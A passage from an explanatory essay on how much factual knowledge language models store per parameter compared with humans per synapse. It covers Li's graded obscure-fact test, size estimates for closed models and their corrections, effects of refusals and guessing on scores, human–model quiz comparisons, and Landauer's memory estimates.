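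Li sorted the questions into seven grades of 200 each by giving them to six reference models of increasing ability. A question is in the third grade, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second didn't. The seventh grade holds the questions that all six models got wrong.

| Grade | Reference model | Parameters | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? |
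| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | When was Universitas Imelda Medan founded? |
| 7 | None | | In what country is Tadekho Hill? |

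Li dropped questions whose answers follow from a rule. Li also dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which usually meant that the question was ambiguous. Questions about obscure places include a detail such as the country, because "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town or a county. Questions about computer scientists ask for the person's field and a paper, system, institution or co-author. A model that names only the right field gets half credit, because it might have guessed a popular field.

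Another AI model marks the answers, giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal. The overall score is the average of the seven grades' scores. A later check for names shared by several people or places removed 89 more questions, leaving 1,311.

### The result for 93 open models

Li then compared scores with sizes for 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. The smallest had 135 million parameters and the largest 1.6 trillion. A straight line fits the results well if size is on a logarithmic scale:

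accuracy in % ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line gives 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points, and each doubling adds just under 5.

The line has an R² of 0.91, so size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Li also predicted each model's size from its score, using a line fitted to the other models. The typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.5, and 86% were within a factor of three.

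The 93 models exclude some that refuse unusually often or seem to have lost knowledge in later training. In another analysis, Li used 100 open models, and size accounted for 81% of the variation. That relationship is still strong, and the 81% figure is a fairer guide to how well size predicts the knowledge of an arbitrary released model.

### Why ten times the facts add only one grade

In laboratory experiments, a model with ten times as many parameters held ten times as many bits, but on Li's test, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the score by 16 points. These results can both be true because the test takes the same number of questions from every grade, although the grades represent very different numbers of facts.

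Suppose the first of the seven grades stands for a million widely known facts, the second for 10 million less common ones, the third for 100 million, and so on. Suppose also that models learn the common facts first. A model with room for 1 million facts gets the first grade right, one with room for 11 million gets two grades right, and one with room for 111 million gets three. Each roughly tenfold increase in storage adds one grade out of seven, or 14 points, so the score grows with the logarithm of the model's size.

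Real models improve gradually within each grade. In Li's results, a tenfold increase in size adds 7 points in the easiest grade, where most models already score near the maximum, 30 points in the fourth grade and 2 in the seventh. The average over all the grades rises steadily because scores in one grade start to rise as those in another level off.

A modest difference in score can therefore correspond to a large difference in knowledge. The 70-billion-parameter Llama beat the 7-billion-parameter one by about 15 points on the general-knowledge test that Allen-Zhu and Li criticized, which is close to the gap Li's line predicts for any tenfold difference in model size.

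The scores don't show how many more facts the larger model knows, though, because nobody knows how many facts each grade stands for. If each grade stood for three times as many facts as the one before, instead of ten times as many, the same scores would mean a model needs ten times the parameters to know about three times as much. For the same reason, nobody can convert the scores into bits per parameter.

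### How much of the line comes from the test's design

Li used models of increasing size to grade the questions, then found that larger models answer more of them. This result is partly circular, and simple arithmetic shows to what extent.

If each reference model answered every question up to its own grade and none beyond it, the five with published sizes would score from one-seventh to five-sevenths, or 14%, 29%, 43%, 57% and 71%. They actually scored 17%, 34%, 47%, 55% and 74%. The expected scores rise by 57 points between 0.5 billion and 1 trillion parameters because of the test's design. That is about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size, almost the same as the 16 that Li reported. With three reference models over the same range instead of five, and therefore five grades in total, the slope would have been about 12.

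The design therefore mostly determines the slope. It also explains some of the straightness, since the reference models are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. But the design does not force the other 88 open models to fall near the same line. Most come from other companies, which trained them on different text, and they could have stored quite different rare facts. Their closeness to the line is evidence that size largely determines how far a model's knowledge extends into obscure facts, whoever trained it.

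Questions that nobody graded by model size provide better evidence. Scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, fit the logarithm of model size with an R² of 0.90, though for only ten open models. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each publication existed and whether the model had its title, authors, year and other details right. Smith co-founded the service, but his co-authors compared it with human reviewers and found that it never passed a made-up reference as real.

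Among 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references rose with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.79). Larger models also recalled less-cited work. The publications that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models recalled almost nothing. For example, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book with different years.

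Within the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, a tenfold increase in model size added 22 to 24 points on this test, compared with 16 on Li's. Both tests show that larger models know more, but the size of the gain depends on the questions.

Smith and colleagues explain their results by interference, as in an associative memory. Each appearance of a fact in the training text strengthens the model's memory of it, and larger models have less interference, so they can recall facts that are stored more weakly. But facts quickly become rarer further down a list ordered from most to least common. In a database of about 65,000 scholarly concepts, a concept ten times further down such a list was about 17 times rarer.

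With simple assumed values for the quantities that couldn't be measured, the number of facts a model can recall grows as its size to the power 0.41. A model ten times larger would then recall about two and a half times as many facts. The exact power depends on assumptions that can't be checked individually against the data. This slower growth is still compatible with the laboratory results, because every invented person appeared equally often in those experiments, while the facts that a larger released model could add are the ones its training text mentions least.

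### Total and active parameters

Many released models are mixture-of-experts models. One version of Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for each token. On Li's test it scored about as well as a typical model with 356 billion parameters.

Across the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the sample, total parameters predicted scores better (R² = 0.67) than active parameters did (R² = 0.41). Smith and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models followed the same trend as ordinary models when measured by total parameters. Both results agree with the laboratory finding that idle experts still hold facts.

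But the gap between 0.67 and 0.41 exaggerates the difference. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, point out that most of these models have between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, and it's hard for a quantity that varies so little to predict much. In the first version of Li's study, predictions of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.69 for active parameters and 1.49 for total.

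It's less clear whether a parameter in a mixture-of-experts model holds as much as one in an ordinary model. Li's mixture-of-experts models scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary ones of the same total size, while those that Smith and colleagues tested did worse than ordinary ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained both kinds on the same data, the mixture-of-experts models held about a quarter less per parameter. Their controlled experiment is the better guide, because released models differ in their data as well as their design.

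### Estimating the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Li's main purpose was to estimate those sizes from the models' scores, using the line. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which is 58.4 points above the line's value at 1 billion parameters. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, that gap equals 3.67 tenfold increases, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters.

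| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

Each range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Using the line to infer size from score magnifies small errors, since a model that scores 5 points too high appears twice as large as it is. Each estimate is the size of open model expected to get the same score, which may differ from the closed model's actual parameter count.

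The ranges cover only the scatter of open models around one line, and that line depends on how the test is scored. The first version of Li's study put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely online. Sturgeon and Chan then re-ran the analysis and found two main problems.

The first problem was in the scoring, which then took off a point for each wrong answer. A small model that guessed a lot should have had negative scores in the hard grades, but Li's code raised these to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised small models' scores and made the line less steep, so a high score seemed to require an enormous model. The second problem was that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, most of them in the hard grades. After correcting both problems, Sturgeon and Chan estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 1.5 trillion parameters,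 with a range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They warned readers not to rely on that estimate either.

Li replied that he had produced the study with AI agents in about four days. He listed 12 combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, and agreed that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His revised version removes the penalty for wrong answers, so scores can no longer be negative, and gives the estimate of 4.7 trillion in the table. Even with the revised questions, other penalties would give estimates between 1 trillion and 4.9 trillion.

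Another weakness is the lack of very large models to calibrate against. The largest open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the next largest, from the Kimi family, have about a trillion. An estimate of 4.7 trillion extends the line to about three times the size of the largest model on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro also fits the line poorly. It scored 60.1% when it answered at once, which corresponds to 181 billion parameters on the line, and 77.3% when it could reason first, which corresponds to 2.2 trillion. The much smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 74.8% without reasoning first, which corresponds to 1.5 trillion.

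### Refusals, guesses and later training

After the main training run, developers train a model further to make it a useful assistant. Much of this training teaches the model when to answer and when to reply "I don't know", and it can change the model's score more than a tenfold difference in size does.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor, Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. Among questions in the fifth grade, the older model refused 15% and the newer one 85%. Sonnet 4 may well store many of the answers it didn't give, but its score doesn't reflect them. The estimated parameter counts for Claude Opus also fall as refusals rise, from about 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Anthropic probably didn't shrink the model by four-fifths in two releases, so the figure of 236 billion is better read as a minimum.

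An open model shows the effect more clearly, because its size is public. DeepSeek V3.1 has 671 billion parameters and scored 58.9%. Nex-AGI trained it further to make Nex-N1, which scored 38.4%, typical of a model with 8 billion parameters. On questions in the fourth grade, DeepSeek V3.1 answered 72% correctly. Nex-N1 answered 22% correctly and only 4% wrongly, so it must have declined most of the rest.

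Guessing, by contrast, raises scores. When GPT-4.1 didn't know the answer to a question in the hardest three grades, it gave a wrong answer at least 98% of the time instead of declining, and some guesses like these will be right by luck. Small models guess too. SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, answered 18% of the seventh-grade questions correctly, close to GPT-5.5's 20%, even though it missed 18% of the easiest questions. A model that size hasn't learned the world's most obscure facts, so the seventh grade probably measures guessing more than knowledge.

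No single penalty for wrong answers is fair to every model. Without a penalty, the size estimates are 538 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1. With a penalty of two points for each wrong answer, the estimates become 1.5 trillion and 1.3 trillion, which reverses their order. These problems affect judgments about a single model more than the overall trend, because the trend still appears across dozens of models that behave differently.

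### Facts that models store but can't recall

A model may also give a wrong answer about a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To show that it had stored a fact, a model had to complete the sentence stating the fact, or answer a question about it, after reading the passage of about 100 words that led up to it. The passage doesn't contain the answer but resembles the text that the model probably trained on. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, it had to say where the band Oasis played their first concert, and which band played their first concert at the Boardwalk club. It had eight tries at each question, and more than half of the tries that could be marked had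 to be right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. The gap between storage and direct recall was widest for little-known facts and for questions that reversed the order in the original text. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's small models could recite a fixed biography but not answer questions about it.

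The standard for knowing a fact was much stricter than for storing it, which widens the gap. A long passage can also help a model narrow down an answer it never stored, though Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that no one could guess from the passage. Wikipedia facts are among the best covered in training data, so the figure of 95–98% doesn't apply to the founding dates of obscure universities. Still, the results show that a score on a question test can understate what a model has stored. Li found that reasoning helped less, with an average gain of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models and no gain in the hardest grade, where the models had probably stored little that reasoning could recover.

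### Have newer models packed in more facts?

Developers have become much better at getting high test scores from small models. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this as "capability density". They trained a family of reference models and worked out how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's score. Density is that size divided by the model's actual size, so a model with 2 billion parameters that matches a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

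Among 29 open models, the highest density available at each date doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend Xiao and colleagues call the Densing Law. A model with 2.4 billion parameters from February 2024 matched or beat one with 7 billion from September 2023. But four of the study's five tests covered logic, mathematics or programming, and only the academic exam MMLU depended heavily on knowledge.

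Li tested whether the same trend holds for facts. In the set of 100 open models, a model twice as large scores about 4.5 points higher on his test. If models of a fixed size held twice as many facts every 3.5 months, their scores should rise by about 1.3 points a month. The actual rise between September 2023 and June 2026 was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33).

Li ran the same comparison on scores that developers had published for other tests:

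| Test | Subject | Open models | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Academic questions | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's test | Facts of varying obscurity | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

Models of a given size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning, and they have hardly improved on the two tests of plain facts.

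This result has held up better than the size estimates. Sturgeon and Chan repeated the analysis on the first version of the data, allowing for differences between companies and model families and trying both ways of handling negative scores. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. Scores in that version penalized wrong answers, which favors models that decline to answer, so newer models' refusals are unlikely to be hiding a large gain in knowledge.

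The evidence is weaker for the claim that facts per parameter haven't improved at all since 2023, because the data rule out progress at anything like the speed of the Densing Law but not slow progress. At 0.13 points a month, a model released in June 2026 would store about as much factual knowledge as one twice its size from September 2023. At the top of the confidence interval, facts per parameter would double about every 13 months.

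Li also tracked the average model, while Xiao and colleagues tracked the best one at each date. A few developers could therefore have found ways to store more facts without changing the average much. The Densing Law is also open to another explanation. Sturgeon and Chan note that developers have been training small models with more and more computation, which could raise density even if they haven't found a better way to use parameters.

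The trend would be flat if released models had already reached their storage capacity. Further training at the same size could then improve reasoning but could add few new facts without displacing old ones. The trend would also be flat if models had spare capacity but today's training text mentioned obscure facts as rarely as it did in 2023. Laboratory models needed to see each fact about 1,000 times to reach capacity, and the founding date of Universitas Imelda Medan may appear fewer than 100 times on the whole web.

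## How much a person knows for each synapse

Larger models know more obscure facts than smaller ones. The second premise of Hinton's argument is that a large model also knows more facts than any one person does. Several research teams have asked models and people the same questions, and their results mostly support the premise, as long as "facts" means things on public record.

### Models and people on the same quizzes

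Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, collected 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app, along with the share of players who had answered each one correctly. That share averaged 41.6%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 95.0% of the questions correctly.

The players were at a disadvantage because they were racing to press a buzzer and could answer before they had seen the whole question, while GPT-4o was given all of it. Sugiura and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4o on questions cut short. It got 76.0% right from the first half of the text and 44.2% from the first quarter, which was still slightly more than the players got right.

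OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, but the result doesn't depend on using a very large model. Sarashina2, a Japanese model with 70 billion parameters, got 91.8% of the full questions right. A brain has about 1,400 synapses for each of Sarashina2's parameters.

GPT-4o made some mistakes that most people wouldn't. Two-thirds of players knew that the portable light named after the Ancient Greek word for "torch" is a lantern, but GPT-4o often answered "torch". Its score also fell from 96.6% for answers with their own Wikipedia article to 87.3% for answers with no entry at all, while the players' average fell only from 41.9% to 40.5%.

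Nobody knows how skilled these players were, and it is hard to judge the best of them from an average. For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) recruited experienced players for live tournaments in which 17 human teams and three models competed. Each of the 243 questions was a series of clues ordered from hard to easy, and a team could interrupt as soon as it thought it knew the answer. The top quarter of the human teams had a peak rate of correct interruptions more than twice that of the best model, and GPT-4 was behind half the human teams for most of each question.

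The contest favored people, though. The writers could see an older model's guesses as they worked and rewrote clues it answered correctly, so the questions were unusually hard for models. Each human team could also pool what several people knew. The models lost partly because they interrupted with wrong answers far more often than people did. Sung and colleagues concluded that the models were more accurate than people overall but worse at judging when they were right. The strongest models in the tournament were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

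### Breadth and depth

A model can store more knowledge than a person overall but less about some topics. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on 8,640 French quiz questions covering 288 topics. The models were good at history and geography but weaker on music, films, celebrities and news. All 30 gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, a town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant.

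Mosolova and Seddah then gave five French speakers the questions from the models' six best and six worst topics. The models scored higher than the people on their six best topics and lower on their six worst. On the worst topics, people's scores fell gradually from beginner questions to expert ones, but the models scored close to 25% at every level, which is what guessing among four answers would get.

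The sample was only five people, and because the topics were picked by the models' own scores, half the test would show the models at their worst. The models also could not reason before answering, since the software took whichever answer they gave the highest probability. But the result fits the evidence from released models that their knowledge of a subject depends on how often it appears in their training text. People often hear about films and singers in places that never become training text.

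None of these tests compared a model with specialists in the specialists' own fields, where the result could differ from that of a general quiz. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 fields, each with a million bits of knowledge. A specialist who knows 90% of one field and 1% of every other knows about 10.9 million bits. A model that knows half of every field knows 500 million bits, or 46 times as much, but every specialist would beat it in their own field. Such a model fits Hinton's description of a "not very good expert at everything".

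Quizzes also leave out personal knowledge, such as the layout of a childhood home or the sound of a colleague's voice, which a full count of a person's memory would have to include.

### Confident wrong answers

When Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge in bits, a model that put nearly all its probability on a wrong date could get a negative score, lower than the score for no answer. People can be scored the same way.

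In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered yes-or-no questions and gave the probability that they were right. They got 66% of the answers right overall, and 81% of those they were completely sure about. Someone who is right 81% of the time and claims to be 81% sure scores 0.30 bits per question, out of a possible 1. If they claimed to be 99% sure, they would score −0.27 bits, which is worse than a coin toss.

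GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people, and just as overconfident when completely sure. But people became less overconfident as they became less sure, and overall they were far less overconfident than models of similar accuracy. In a study described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people lowered their estimates of their own scores after taking a test, but chatbots didn't.

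Some newer models' stated confidence is about as reliable as a person's. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) grades confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The one human tester scored 0.105, and the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, compared with the tester's 70.5%. The tasks included mathematics and spatial puzzles, so these percentages don't measure stored facts.

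Penalizing wrong answers doesn't change who wins the Japanese quiz. Taking off a point for each one would lower GPT-4o's score from 95% to 90% at worst, and it could not raise the players' average. The penalty matters more for very obscure facts, where some models nearly always guess instead of declining to answer.

The second premise therefore holds for a typical person's knowledge of publicly recorded facts. It probably also holds for any person if it refers to total knowledge across all topics, but no test has compared the totals directly.

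### Two estimates of what people remember

Quiz scores can't confirm Hinton's claim that models know thousands of times more than a person. GPT-4o got only 2.3 times as many answers right as the average player. But people write quiz questions about things other people might know, so quizzes rarely ask about the minor hills and small-town founding dates in the upper grades of Li's test. Comparing total knowledge requires an estimate, in bits, of how much a person knows.

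In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer published an estimate of how much information people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes to days later. He calculated how many bits they had retained, often by comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, and divided that by the time they had spent on it.

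The rate was close to two bits per second for every kind of material, which adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits over a lifetime. It matches the two bits per parameter in language models only by coincidence.

As a check, a person who stored two bits a second for 16 waking hours a day would accumulate a billion bits in 24 years and nearly 3 billion in 70. The true figure could easily be lower, because few people spend all day studying and tests given within days don't account for what people forget over the following years. It could also be higher, because Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle. Merkle considers the estimate accurate to within about a factor of ten.

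Landauer's other methods gave about the same total, according to *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019). In one, he calculated that people need to store 10 to 14 bits about each picture to recognize pictures as well as they do. In a 2002 conference talk, he estimated a person's knowledge of words at 400 million bits, as an audience member recalls in *On Counting Wisps* (2015).

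A billion bits is about as much information as 20 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contain, or a fourteenth of what they estimate Wikipedia and textbooks contain. That total covers everything a person retains, including faces and tunes, so the share that would help in a quiz must be smaller.

Mollica and Piantadosi separately estimated how much information an adult stores about English. They assumed that a person knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that learning the meaning of each one takes about one bit for each of 300 dimensions of meaning, which gives 12 million bits. Sounds, spoken word forms, word frequencies and grammar bring the total to 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million bits. Grammar accounts for only about 700 bits.

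By these estimates, knowing a language takes up little more than 1% of what a person remembers. At two bits per parameter, those 12.5 million bits would fit in about 6 million parameters, but no language model that small can use English as an adult does. Mollica and Piantadosi left out much of what makes speech fluent, such as knowing which words are likely to come next and what a speaker is hinting at. A network may also need far more connections to use knowledge than to store it. The two-bit figure applies to facts that a model only has to look up, so it can't be used to estimate how many parameters a person's skills would need.

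### Dividing by 100 trillion synapses

With Landauer's estimate, the knowledge per synapse is a simple division:

1 billion bits ÷ 100 trillion synapses = 0.00001 bits per synapse

That is one bit for every 100,000 synapses. A language model under good conditions stores two bits per parameter, which is 200,000 times as much. This ratio is close to the factor of 100,000 implied by Hinton's round numbers.

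Half a billion parameters storing two bits each could hold a billion bits, enough for everything Landauer thought a person remembers. The smallest of Li's reference models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, is that size. It could name the capital of Norway but not the composer of the *Enigma Variations*, so a model can have room for a billion bits and still lack knowledge that an educated person has.

All three inputs to the ratio are uncertain, starting with the number of synapses. Merkle cites estimates from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and many synapses serve movement, vision or breathing instead of memory for facts and events. Nobody knows what share to count, but if it were a tenth, the ratio would fall to 20,000.

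The second is how much the model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored well under two bits per parameter when each fact appeared fewer times in training or when the training text included junk.

The third is how much the person remembers. Landauer's experiments could have missed a great deal, especially remembered scenes and practiced skills. If people retain a thousand times as much as he estimated, the total would be a trillion bits.

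Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give reasons to doubt a figure as high as a trillion bits. They used a range of tasks, including typing and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, to estimate how fast people can take in information. The record holder for memorizing a shuffled deck of cards looked at it for 12.74 seconds. The order of 52 cards carries 226 bits, so the rate was about 18 bits per second. Most of the other tasks gave rates near 10. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years would acquire about 30 billion bits. Reaching a trillion in that time would require more than 300 bits per second.

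People see far more than they can report, and some of it might change their synapses without their noticing. Zheng and Meister accept that nobody can rule this out, because an experimenter can only find out what is in a brain through behavior, which is just as slow. But they know of no convincing account of how it would happen, so a trillion bits is better treated as an extreme case than as a rival estimate.

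The table shows the effect of changing each input, and then of changing all three at once:

| What changes | Bits per synapse | Bits per parameter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00001 | 2 | 200,000 |
| The model had 100 exposures to each fact | 0.00001 | 1 | 100,000 |
| A tenth of synapses count | 0.0001 | 2 | 20,000 |
| The person remembers 30 billion bits | 0.0003 | 2 | 6,700 |
| The model's training text was seven-eighths junk | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 5,000 |
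| The person remembers a trillion bits | 0.01 | 2 | 200 |
| A tenth of synapses, a trillion bits and junk text | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The estimate of what people remember can change the ratio by a factor of 1,000, more than the model's training (40) or the share of synapses that hold the knowledge (10). No single change brings the ratio below 200. A synapse stores more than a parameter only if all three take their extreme values, and then only twice as much. If a person stores 30 billion bits in a tenth of their synapses and a model stores one bit per parameter, the ratio is still about 330.

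Unless people store vastly more than anyone has measured, a person holds much less retrievable knowledge per synapse than a well-trained model holds per parameter.

### A full store and one of unknown fullness

The ratio of 200,000 compares how much a language model can store with how much a person has stored. The figure of two bits per parameter comes from models filled to capacity. The 0.00001 bits per synapse is the amount a person remembers divided by their number of synapses, which may be using very little of their capacity.

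A language model in the same position would get the same score. If a model with 100 trillion parameters were trained only on 20 million invented biographies of about 50 bits each, it would hold about a billion bits, or 0.00001 bits per parameter, even if every parameter had room for two bits. Its score would be 200,000 times lower than that of a smaller model filled to capacity because it had very little to learn, not because its parameters were worse.

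Landauer made clear that he had measured what people remember rather than their capacity. Mollica and Piantadosi cite his 1988 reply to a critic, titled *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*.

Researchers could not repeat the model experiments on a person, because storing two bits in each of 100 trillion synapses at 10 bits per second would take more than 600,000 years. They can estimate a synapse's capacity only indirectly, from its physical properties or from theories of how networks store patterns.

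One physical property of a synapse is its size, and larger synapses are generally stronger. According to PsyPost's *memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*, one team found that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough for each to store 4.7 bits. Across 100 trillion synapses, that gives 470 trillion bits, or 235 times what a trillion-parameter model could hold at two bits per parameter.

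Comparing a synapse's 4.7 bits with a parameter's 2 would favor the synapse, however, because synapse size shows how many different values a connection can take, and by that measure an ordinary parameter has 16 bits. Language models use only part of this capacity to store knowledge. A model rounded to 8 bits per parameter still stores 2 bits of knowledge in each, a quarter of its capacity. If synapses used the same fraction, each would hold about 1.2 bits. They might hold much less, since the weakest network in the theoretical comparison, a Hopfield network with two-valued weights, stores about 0.1 bits per connection.

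| What the comparison counts | Bits per synapse | Bits per parameter | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse sizes against stored facts | 4.7 | 2 | Synapse, by 2.4 times |
| Distinguishable values in both | 4.7 | 16 | Parameter, by 3.4 times |
| Facts, if synapses use a quarter of their range | 1.2 | 2 | Parameter, by 1.7 times |
| Facts, if synapses are like a two-valued Hopfield network | 0.1 | 2 | Parameter, by 20 times |

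Comparing capacity with capacity shrinks the parameter's advantage from a factor of 200,000 to at most 20, and possibly to less than 1. The third row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, but nobody has measured how much of their range synapses use. In Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, the psychologist Paul Reber cautions that "we still don't really know how to scale up" from the strength of synapses to complex memories. The popular estimate of 100 terabytes for the whole brain, quoted in AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain*, is weaker still because it assumes one byte per synapse.

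These capacities also give a rough idea of how full the brain is. Zheng and Meister allowed 5 bits per synapse, or 500 trillion bits, which is more than 10,000 times what they think a person could take in over a lifetime. They call this capacity a vast overestimate, because it assumes that every combination of synaptic strengths would make a working brain. At 0.1 bits per synapse, the capacity would be 10 trillion bits. Landauer's billion bits would fill 0.01% of that, and a century of constant learning at 10 bits per second would fill 0.3%.

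The percentages assume that the brain stores each bit about as compactly as these networks do. If it uses thousands of synapses for each bit, it could be nearly full while holding very little information, and Landauer's figure can't rule that out.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) poses a dilemma about GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, which has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. If GPT-3 also stores about a thousandth as much knowledge as a brain, the essay argues, then brains must waste many of their connections, because neuroscientists often consider one synapse equivalent to thousands of parameters. If GPT-3 stores less than a hundred-thousandth as much, it is hard to say what all the brain's extra knowledge could be. This is a dilemma only if the brain's connections are in use, because a mostly empty brain could have far more capacity than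 GPT-3 without storing far more knowledge.

The essay also mentions people who lost half of their brain to surgery early in life and still developed well. They had most of their learning ahead of them, so the remaining half must have had room for it. This is direct evidence of spare capacity, but only of a factor of two, while a brain that held 0.01% of what it could would have a factor of 10,000.

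## Why people retain so few facts per synapse

If a person remembers a billion bits, the brain has about 100,000 synapses for each bit. Hinton thinks models store more per connection because they learn better than brains do. The 200,000-fold gap between models and people could also arise because people take in so little text, new memories overwrite old ones, forgetting is useful, or most synapses do things other than store facts. Several of these explanations may be partly true, but some could account for much more of the gap than others.

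### A better learning rule

At an October 2023 panel recorded by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), Hinton said that digital models "can pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights". That spring, he had come to suspect that they are "probably just a better form of intelligence", one that evolution couldn't produce because it uses so much energy. He had thought for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but he no longer really believed this.

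Hinton had described the same difference earlier, in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), without treating it as a sign that machines were superior. He noted that a network with a few billion parameters can translate moderately well between 50 languages. A cubic millimeter of mouse cortex contains about a billion synapses, and a voxel, the smallest unit of a typical brain scan, covers about eight cubic millimeters. Hinton assumed that a voxel of human cortex has fewer synapses than one of mouse cortex, but still well over a billion. He would be very surprised if a brain fitted 50 languages into one voxel, so he concluded that backpropagation packs more information into each connection than the brain does.

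That argument depends on a guess about how much of a brain 50 languages would occupy. It also doesn't show whether people retain few facts per synapse because of a poor learning rule or because of spare capacity, since a brain with plenty of synapses wouldn't need to fit anything into one voxel.

In theory, the Hebbian rule lets simple networks store about a quarter of the maximum possible amount when the task is to recall facts, and about a fourteenth when the patterns are evenly split. If brains used the Hebbian rule and models used the best possible one, the difference would explain roughly a factor of 4 to 14 and leave a factor of at least 14,000 unexplained.

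Backpropagation also stores very little per parameter when it has little to learn, as one of Hinton's own experiments shows. He took a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits and trained a network with about half a billion parameters to read them. He chose that size to give the network about as many parameters per example as a brain has synapses per glance. The network worked, and it very quickly stopped making errors on its training examples. Each correct answer is one of ten digits and carries 3.3 bits, so all the answers together carry about 200,000 bits:

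200,000 bits ÷ 500 million parameters = 0.0004 bits per parameter

That is a five-thousandth of the two bits per parameter that language models store with the same learning rule. A low ratio of knowledge to connections is therefore weak evidence that the learning rule is bad.

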